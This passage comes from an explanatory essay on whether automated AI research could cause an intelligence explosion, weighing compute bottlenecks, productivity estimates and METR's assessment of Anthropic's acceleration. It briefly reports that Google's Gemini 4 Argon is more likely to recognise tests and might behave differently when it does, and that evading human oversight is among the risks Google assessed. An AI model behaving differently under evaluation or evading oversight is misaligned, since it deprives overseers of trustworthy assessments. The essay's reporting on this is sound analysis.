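Davidson and colleagues describe two feedback loops besides the one in which AI improves software. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, AI and robots build more chips. Both take longer than the software loop.

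A new AI model takes about three months to train, and smaller improvements to an existing model take much less. New chip designs can go into production within weeks, but factories need many months to produce enough of them to matter. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled roughly every 12 months, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that it takes about a year to produce as many AI chips as already exist. To increase the number of chips much faster, companies need new factories, which take years to build.

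AI companies will probably automate software research first as well. This research happens entirely on computers, and the companies have direct access to their own staff's work and can generate the training data they need. Much of the knowledge in chip design is held at other companies, where experienced engineers pass it on to apprentices, and new designs and processes have to be tested in physical experiments. Chip production also needs capable robots, which have been slow to arrive.

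| Loop | Typical delay | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance together with the faster loops | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months | about 50% | | 13 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | many months | about 65% | about 75% | 6 more |
| Chip production | years | about 80% | about 90% | 5 more on Earth |

The slower loops are more likely to accelerate. In hardware research, doubling all inputs has historically led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar, though part of that came from manufacturing experience rather than research. In chip production, if robots can build every kind of factory and machine, including robots, then twice as many robots can build twice as much. Any improvement in the robots takes the returns above 1, unless scarce materials become harder to extract faster than technology improves. The probabilities are the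 judgements of Davidson and colleagues, and they leave out regulation, war and other human causes of delay.

The comparable-cost threshold concerns the software loop, since it covers teams that improve AI capabilities, not factories. If that loop slowed down because r was below 1, the chip loops could still restart it later. New chips would run more automated researchers and experiments, and would make it possible to use software that was unusable on the old ones. But governments and companies would have years to see the acceleration coming, and several countries' chip industries would have to take part. A software explosion, by contrast, could happen entirely within one company's existing data centres.

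### What Chan and colleagues conclude

In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues conclude that the available evidence is compatible with an explosion driven by software alone, and that automating AI research might soon trigger one. Unlike Forethought, they give no probability. They are the most prominent group to address the question so far. Besides Hinton and Bengio, they include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

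The authors are most confident that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion, although they describe the data as limited and the assumptions as stylised. They call the evidence on experiment compute mixed and the evidence on hard-to-automate tasks indirect, and they have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. They agree with Cunningham and colleagues that productivity gains haven't yet reached the level needed, but say gains from newer systems are probably getting close.

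Their main result is that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. They use an estimate that software improvements double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. With Ho and Whitfill's average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, and nine doublings take 17 months. Because the calculation starts at today's pace, with no initial jump from a larger workforce, it fits a company that has just replaced its researchers one for one at equal cost.

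The estimate of a year and a half depends heavily on λ, and a λ of 1.40 is implausibly high. If λ is 0.5 and β is lower in the same proportion, r is still about 1.4 and progress still accelerates, but each doubling takes 91% as long as the last, and the pace takes about 3.7 years to rise tenfold. By then software would have to become about 15 million times more efficient, compared with less than 400 times in the original calculation, so r would have much more opportunity to fall.

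Chan and colleagues say their estimate of a year and a half holds only if r stays at its estimated level and no other bottleneck emerges. The paper is a good reason to take rapid acceleration seriously, but its estimate is closer to the fast end of the range that fits the evidence than to the middle.

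## What could slow or stop the loop

In the growth model, automated researchers are the only input that grows. Real research also requires chips for experiments and, at present, people for the parts that models do badly. If either stays scarce while automated researchers multiply, each additional researcher will contribute less, and the loop may stall.

### More researchers on the same chips

The company in the earlier example has 1,000 researchers and a computing budget of $20 billion a year, or $20 million per researcher. Suppose it reaches cost parity and spends half the budget on running 10,000 automated researchers. The remaining $10 billion has to cover experiments and training runs for all 11,000 researchers, which is about $900,000 each. Even if they all have excellent ideas, each has less than a twentieth of the computing power that each human researcher had before to test them.

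Sceptics argue that researchers eventually have to test every promising idea in an experiment that needs a lot of computing power. If so, a company's supply of chips limits how many ideas it can test in a year, no matter how many researchers propose them. How much this would slow the loop depends on how far researchers can make up for a shortage of chips.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). Suppose researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of computing. If σ is 1, companies use twice as much computing per researcher. If σ is 2, they use four times as much, because chips can easily replace people. If σ is 0, they use the same amount as before, because every researcher needs a fixed amount of computing. Economists call the two inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

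For a company that spends equal amounts on researchers and experiment compute, the standard formula is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where F is research effort, K is experiment compute and L is the number of researchers, all set to 1 at the start. (If σ is exactly 1, F is the square root of K × L.) The table shows what happens to research effort if the company adds researchers but no chips.

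| σ | Twice the researchers | Ten times | A hundred times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 times the effort | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

Whenever σ is below 1, adding researchers can raise research effort only up to a ceiling, but that ceiling can be high. With a σ of 0.8, research effort could still grow almost 16-fold, which would fit a year of progress into less than a month if there were no penalty for parallel work. The ceiling is lower for research that spends more on chips. For the team that spends $10 million on staff and $40 million on experiments, a σ of 0.5 would allow a gain of only 25%.

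### Attempts to measure the trade-off

The main attempt to estimate σ for AI research is Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They first work out that if σ is below 1 and the number of chips is fixed, research effort can't grow past its ceiling, so progress can keep accelerating only if new ideas become easier to find as the field advances. They consider that implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

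They then collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They measured how much computing per employee rose as chips became cheaper relative to wages. It rose faster than the ratio of wages to chip prices, which gave an estimated σ of 2.58. On that estimate, researchers can replace chips fairly easily, so a shortage of chips wouldn't stop the loop.

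Their other specification gives the opposite result. It assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, which take more compute as the models grow. Better algorithms don't help, because a method that makes training twice as efficient also doubles the effective compute of the company's best models, so the same chips still run the same number of near-frontier experiments. The estimate of σ here is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that additional researchers are useless without additional experiments.

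The data aren't good enough to distinguish between the two. Headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The biggest gap is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu did not observe. They assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024.

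This assumption especially weakens the second estimate. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, yet that number is one of the two inputs whose effect the model is supposed to measure. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The first estimate has a different problem, which is that companies may have bought more chips because larger models kept turning out better, and would have done so even if chips hadn't become cheaper. The study shows how much depends on σ, but it doesn't establish whether σ is above or below 1.

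### Choosing better and smaller experiments

The main reply to the compute objection is that good researchers waste fewer experiments. Suppose one tested idea in 20 works. If automated researchers choose well enough that one in five works, the same chips yield four times as many improvements. But better judgement can raise the yield to at most 20 times the original, because at that point every experiment succeeds.

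Researchers can also run smaller experiments. If they can trust results from models a thousandth the size of the company's largest, they can run a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu's second specification holds constant how well researchers can predict large-scale results from small experiments, so automated researchers who did this better than people would loosen the limit.

Some methods help only large models, though. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that methods for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for frontier models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In the extreme case they consider, a better algorithm helps only if the company has enough computing power to use it, so capabilities eventually stop improving on a fixed set of chips. But they also argue that companies kept buying more chips and so had a strong reason to look for methods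 that work at large scale. Automated researchers confined to fixed hardware would instead search for methods that suit it, as university groups already do.

That reply is plausible but untested. A shortage of chips will probably slow the loop considerably, because better judgement can get more out of the available chips but can't replace them. The available measurements don't show whether a shortage would stop the loop.

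### When people still do part of the work

If a project takes 100 days and AI can do 90 days' worth of it instantly, the project still takes ten days. Automating 90% of the work at unlimited speed therefore makes the project at most ten times as fast, if the rest is unchanged. In general, the speed-up is

1 ÷ (1 − a + a/s),

where a is the share of the work that AI takes over and s is how many times faster AI does it.

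| Share automated | AI ten times as fast | AI at unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | no limit |

If 90% of the work is automated, making the AI infinitely fast instead of ten times as fast less than doubles the pace of research. Automating the last few per cent matters far more than speeding up the part already automated. This is also why engineers can report huge gains on their own tasks while their company's models improve only somewhat faster.

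The share of tasks that need people can shrink, which would raise the limit. If that share falls from 10% to 5%, the maximum speed-up doubles from 10 to 20 times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models growth on the assumption that every improvement in AI technology reduces this share. The model leaves out shortages of experiment compute, so it can't show what happens when both limits apply.

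At the comparable-cost threshold, human labour inside the research teams would no longer be a limit. A model that can do the work of any capabilities team must be able to do the tasks that resisted automation longest, including choosing questions and interpreting puzzling results. A company whose model can replace only 39 of its 40 teams may still have to wait for the people in the last one, which is the best reason to treat full automation differently from a very good assistant.

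Some delays would remain. Managers might still have to approve budgets, and large training runs would still take months. Testing also takes time. To learn whether a new model can manage a three-month project without losing track of it, a company has to run one, although a fast model might finish it in weeks. Some faults appear only after many customers have used a product in ways the company didn't anticipate. A company could skip some of this testing for a model it uses only internally, but its researchers would then be building on it without knowing its faults.

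### Why progress may come in spurts

Automation may also improve only some parts of AI. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes whose computing costs add up. Suppose each accounts for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one. Making that process a hundred times more efficient cuts the total cost by 49.5%, so training becomes almost twice as efficient. Further work on the same process can then save at most another 0.5% of the original cost.

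Progress could accelerate and then stall on a part of the process that AI can't improve, a pattern that has been called a growth spurt. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If a program uses a chip at half its maximum capacity, no researcher can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. A growth spurt could look very much like the start of an intelligence explosion to people inside an AI company, because both begin with rapid gains.

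A model above the comparable-cost threshold could work on the stalled process as well as people can, so a spurt would be less likely to end because the model lacked ability. The spurt could still end because the remaining improvements were expensive to find.

### Judging work that is hard to check

AI systems have improved fastest where a computer can check the answer. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, describes the ideal conditions for this improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) as unlimited practice material, nearly perfect marking and no need to wait for people or the physical world. Chess, formal mathematics and parts of programming come close to meeting these conditions. Naam expects AI to be superhuman in such fields without being superhuman in general.

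Some AI research produces results that are easy to check, such as a program that runs faster while giving the same output. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks like this, including reducing the cost of running models, and less with designing new model architectures, where checking an idea takes a lot of compute. A test on a small model may mislead, and a reliable test may require a large training run.

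Choosing what to work on is harder still. In 15 of Field and colleagues' interviews, participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be the harder part for AI. Two participants thought the difficulty was validation, because AI can produce any number of ideas but has to tell the good ones from the bad. A doctoral student pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable, while machine learning models tend to learn what is typical.

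Some evidence suggests that judgement is improving. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But making a single decision well is easier than directing a project for months, because someone else has already framed the choice.

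An experiment by METR shows how quickly agents can run out of useful ideas, even when the results are easy to check. The task was to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. Agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. The agents' results come from a single run. A more capable model may also find improvements that these agents could not, so the experiment is better evidence of what spending more on a given model achieves than of what its successors will do.

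*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the site Interconnects, makes a broader version of the argument. It predicts that models will become central to their own development, but that friction and repeated work will increase as companies add agents and computing power. It borrows the idea of a "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. The growth model already includes a similar assumption, that ideas get harder to find, so the complexity brake shouldn't count as a separate limit.

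Data may also be a limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. Better filtering of existing text may give only a one-time gain, but automated researchers could keep building new practice tasks. This is easiest where a program can score the answers, so a shortage of data would hold back open-ended judgement more than coding or mathematics.

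### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Naam concludes that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He bases this on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who get a less pessimistic figure from it. He accepts that AI speeds up AI research and expects fully autonomous self-improvement eventually. But he claims that even then, without a major conceptual breakthrough, returns will diminish too quickly for a runaway process.

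Naam's most striking evidence is OpenAI's record of how often its models finish research tasks without help. They succeeded unaided on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimates that in the first seven months of 2026, the models could complete tasks of up to about 15 minutes with 80% reliability. On its own coding tasks, METR found a comparable figure of three hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Extrapolating from benchmark scores would give about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times as long as OpenAI's models managed on real research.

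Naam acknowledges that benchmark tasks differ from real research tasks. Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a scoring rule, while the real tasks, which the threshold concerns, may depend on a conversation that the model never saw. OpenAI's record may also understate what the models could do alone, because researchers may have stepped in to save time rather than to rescue a failure. But the gap is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

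In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam considers whether large numbers of agents could make up for a weak loop. He finds that more agents solve many problems faster, but their ability to solve harder problems levels off quickly, far below the level assumed in models of an intelligence explosion. He says there are fewer experiments on this than he would like, and his result may not hold for agents that developers train to work together.

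The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion by looking at spending. They find that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of it costs more than the last, according to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a summary of the debate on the blog Noahpinion. Costs would rise this way if ideas were getting harder to find, but also if companies were simply willing to pay more for faster progress, so rising costs alone don't show that the loop will fail.

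### A loop that is getting stronger

Cunningham and colleagues agree with Naam that the loop can't yet sustain an acceleration, but they give more weight to where it is heading. They cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. A company wouldn't move scarce chips from experiments to agents on that scale unless it expected the agents to be worth it, though the share may have started out tiny.

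The paper's lead author, Tom Cunningham, and Parker Whitfill, who also co-wrote the study of compute and labour, discuss the paper's conclusions in a METR research note (2026). They do not find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Naam's figure is as uncertain as their estimates because he uses the same model.

Politics and money could slow progress even if the technical conditions are met. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such cancellations would matter most if progress depends on buying more chips. A loop that runs on existing hardware needs no new data centres, though a government could still restrict it.

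### Why Patel changed his mind

In early 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. That November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He now expects AI to be as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

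AI's progress in mathematics changed his view the most. In 2023, he recalls, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million award. Ord had objected that AI can prove things but shows little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that AI got this far without either ability.

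He then argues that this kind of ability is worth more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians value a proof of an obscure conjecture mainly for the theory behind it, while AI companies want methods that work, whether or not anyone can explain why. A system that persistently combines known ideas and keeps whatever helps could therefore make great progress. Patel cites, for example, an AI researcher's view that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

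The argument works well against the claim that AI needs scientific genius before it can automate research, but less well against the objection that compute limits research. A computer can check a formal proof for very little money, but checking a training method means training a model. An AI system that tries a million proofs needs mostly inference compute, while one that tries a million training methods also needs to run a million experiments. Automating mathematics is therefore a good preview of automating AI research only to the extent that small experiments reliably predict results at larger scale.

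Patel's estimate of speed, quoted in Noahpinion's summary, has the same problem. He says that AI works about ten times as fast as people, and that an automated researcher that never stopped would do roughly 50 times as much work a week. That work would include writing code and analysing results, but the experiments in between wouldn't run 50 times as fast.

Patel also cites METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, sceptics reply that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still holds that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive in ordinary jobs, but he claims that AI research needs those abilities less.

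### What AI researchers expect

Field and colleagues interviewed their 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

Interview participants disagreed about how far the process would go. In 16 interviews, technical constraints made participants doubt that growth would be explosive, but only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Participants named computing power as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Some saw the shortage of computing power as an engineering problem that companies could solve by spending more, while others saw it as a physical barrier.

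Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automation through gradual improvement, and said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would take new concepts to overcome, and cited their field's long history of broken promises. Neither group is neutral, since people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join the companies, investors reward optimism, and academic reviewers reward criticism.

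The counts are rough because the sample was small, one person developed the categories, and Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The interviews also took place before the 2026 advances that changed Patel's mind, and some participants may have changed theirs since.

People can disagree more in their arguments than in their forecasts. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that surpasses all human experts before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Both agreed that the difference wasn't huge and that even the lower figure warrants serious preparation.

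### The measurements in dispute

How much AI has raised research productivity so far could explain much of the difference between Naam's conclusions and those of Cunningham and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. The table shows what different productivity gains over those 16 points would imply, with the rest of Cunningham and colleagues' model unchanged.

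| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | How much stronger the loop would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | about 7 times |
| 2 times | 4% | about 3.5 times |
| 4 times | 9% | about 1.7 times |
| 9 times | 15% | strong enough |

Anthropic's staff reported the fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very probably too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Naam's factor of five to ten would correspond to a gain of about 1.3 to 1.6 times. All the reported gains are people's own estimates of their productivity, and research as a whole speeds up less than the people doing it because it also depends on chips. The average shortfall since early 2025 is therefore probably closer to Naam's figure than to 1.7 times. But the gain per point has been rising, so the average may understate the loop's current strength.

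The disagreement with Patel depends more on what an extra automated researcher can achieve without extra chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. This would be cheap, but judging by the first table in this section, the answers would probably be of little use for estimating σ. Doubling the researchers raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, and no manager could estimate that difference reliably. But with a hundred times the researchers, effort doubles if σ is 0.5 and grows 30-fold if it is 2.

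A company could use AI agents to test how much extra labour speeds up research when the number of chips is fixed, an experiment that would need more people than any company could hire. It could give several teams their usual number of chips and vary the amount of AI labour from the normal level to a hundred times as much, then test the resulting methods on a larger model. If progress levelled off as labour increased, the company could repeat the experiment with more chips to find out whether the limit was computing power or a lack of good ideas.

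## How near the systems of late 2026 are

Google assessed its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, in October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D. It also finds that AI is automating some components of the work, but people remain involved.

These findings suggest that Argon is below both of Google DeepMind's ML R&D levels. If research as a whole hasn't become significantly faster, the model hasn't reached the acceleration level, and if people still take part, it probably can't replace the teams. The executive summary, quoted in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review on the blog thezvi, supports this reading. It lists the levels that Google can't rule out the model approaching without safeguards, which cover cyberattacks, dangerous biological information and evading human oversight, but not ML R&D.

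The fact that people are still involved is the weaker of the two pieces of evidence, because Google may not trust Argon's results yet or may never have tried to run a team without people. Neither finding is about cost.

Google calls this a holistic assessment, meaning that assessors weigh many kinds of evidence and then make a judgement. As thezvi points out, the approach works for a company with a strong safety culture and fails for one that only wants to look safe. One advantage over benchmarks is that assessors can consider the speed of Google's own research, which doesn't depend on how Argon behaves in tests. This matters because Argon is much more likely than earlier models to recognise that it is in a test, and it might behave differently when it does.

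### METR's study of Anthropic

METR found a much faster pace at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, draws on work with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. The data included figures on training methods and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for future ones. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff and roughly fifteen interviews. Donations fund METR, which took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens.

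METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is very unsure of this figure and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

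Outsiders would have trouble seeing this acceleration because much of it appears only in unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, whose training runs ended between July and October 2026. Anthropic had earlier reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A company could likewise have a model above the comparable-cost threshold for months before anyone outside had used it.

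The figure of 1.9 also depends on how METR analyses the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4 times. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration since then. If the normal rate were 25% higher, for instance, the present pace would be about 1.5 times normal instead of 1.9. The index also favours tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI improves fastest. But METR notes that some growth rates have risen again recently and that the index has sometimes understated gains in real-world impact.

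METR had not expected to find a clear acceleration, because diminishing returns should have made one hard to achieve. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, another post on thezvi (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), cites AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's earlier prediction of a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's finding deserves somewhat more trust because it contradicted the investigators' expectations.

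### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

AI progress can accelerate for reasons other than the automation of research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People could have invented that method without AI doing any of the research.

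METR is confident that a faster increase in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration. Training compute did grow, but it would have had to grow faster than before to explain the speedup. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025.

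METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, though it calls this figure substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's progress is twice as fast as before, AI's extra contribution is 0.8 times the old rate, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times that rate. That would be a large effect for AI to have on a whole company's research.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by helping them and much less by contributing on its own, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions will soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised the finding by writing that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). A model that could replace any of the company's capabilities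 teams would be able to make those contributions.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that would stop further progress in the next 12 months and found no evidence of significant ones. It isn't confident in that result, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The redactions make the 80% figure the hardest to check. The growth in benchmark scores is a fairly simple measurement that METR could publish with its uncertainty, but according to Rodriguez, Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the share due to AI.

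### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, so METR's result put the company very close to or past it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's position changed as the company prepared to go public.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | public risk report | the acceleration is less than twofold |
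| 26 October | share prospectus | the company might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | first amendment | this has already happened once, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | this model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | second amendment | the company has met the threshold |

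The last two positions are compatible. Anthropic based its decision of 10 November on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. Its policy allows this because the threshold applies when the company either observes or expects a doubling. But the filing doesn't specify which future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects or when, so outsiders can't judge the forecast.

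The August figure was doubtful from the start. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) with what METR disclosed about the private one. Anthropic's private central estimate of the overall acceleration was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

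METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from the private report that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. Describing that figure as "less than 2" is accurate but misleading. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still lean towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

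A model can also meet Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, a test much closer to Google DeepMind's. Zinner reports that, according to the system card, Claude Mythos 5.2 doesn't seem close to meeting this test. This is the most direct public evidence on cost parity so far, and it comes from a company that was about to declare that its research was going twice as fast. However, the judgement covers only one model and leaves open whether Mythos 5.2 lacks the ability, costs too much or both.

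### Why staff estimates run high

Companies often measure automation by surveying their employees. Anthropic did this for its February 2026 risk report, in which it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the evidence didn't support the conclusion. The survey had too few respondents and too few answer options, its framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

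METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because later tests had shown that Opus 4.6 couldn't do R&D in key fields and nobody had reported it automating any of them. But METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report alone. This is a good reason not to treat a company's verdict on its own models as settled, even when it turns out to be right.

In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual workers do.

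If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take about half as long, so the polls and the benchmark trend could both be roughly right. But the trend would also fit a threefold gain on three-quarters of the work, so it doesn't confirm the staff's figure.

Experiments have found much smaller speedups from AI than people report. In early 2025, METR timed experienced open-source developers on tasks with and without AI and found that they took 19% longer with it. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with later tools. For developers who had taken part in the first study, AI now cut the time by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For new recruits, it cut the time by 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

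These results probably understate the benefit. METR found that the experiment was missing the developers and tasks that AI could help most, and it thinks the true speed-up could be much higher for them. The developers also weren't frontier researchers and used tools from 2025. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how far people misjudge their own speed than to how fast Anthropic works now.

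METR (2026) also surveyed technical workers about how much AI raised the value of their work. The workers estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how inaccurate such estimates had been.

Counting output avoids the problem of asking people, but the amount of code merged doesn't directly measure research output. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used several standard economic models to estimate what this implies for research output. In every model, coding agents more than doubled what a researcher produces.

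In a simple version of such a model, research output depends equally on code and on all other work, so it is proportional to the square root of their product. Eight times the code with the same amount of other work then raises output only 2.8-fold. If code has a weight of one third instead, output doubles. Both figures assume that a line of AI-written code is as useful as a line written before 2025. The gain is smaller if AI writes longer programs to do the same job, or if people now build tools they wouldn't previously have bothered with. Other METR staff dispute Kwa's conclusion.

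### Work that AI leads

Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI R&D Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. This is closer to a measure of automation than a productivity figure is, but people still supervise the work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. The figure also doesn't account for some work being harder to hand over. Companies will hand over the easiest work first, so reaching 26% in six months doesn't mean the rest will follow at the same rate.

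The index can't account for a doubling of progress by itself. If the 26% is a share of working time, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast even if Claude did all of that work instantly. The rest of METR's twofold acceleration would have to come from AI helping people with the work they still lead, or from other causes. The first explanation fits what the staff told METR about assistance.

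OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. By OpenAI's measurements, people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Such a system could save a research team a great deal of labour, but the team would still need people to decide what to work on.

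OpenAI's next goal is a system that can make progress on deep learning and alignment as a researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028. The company says it is "making strong progress" towards this, according to the Indian Express. Even on its own schedule, OpenAI was about 16 months from an automated researcher in November 2026, though it could reach the goal early.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole research projects, using two questions from unpublished papers so that the agents couldn't have seen the answers in training. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

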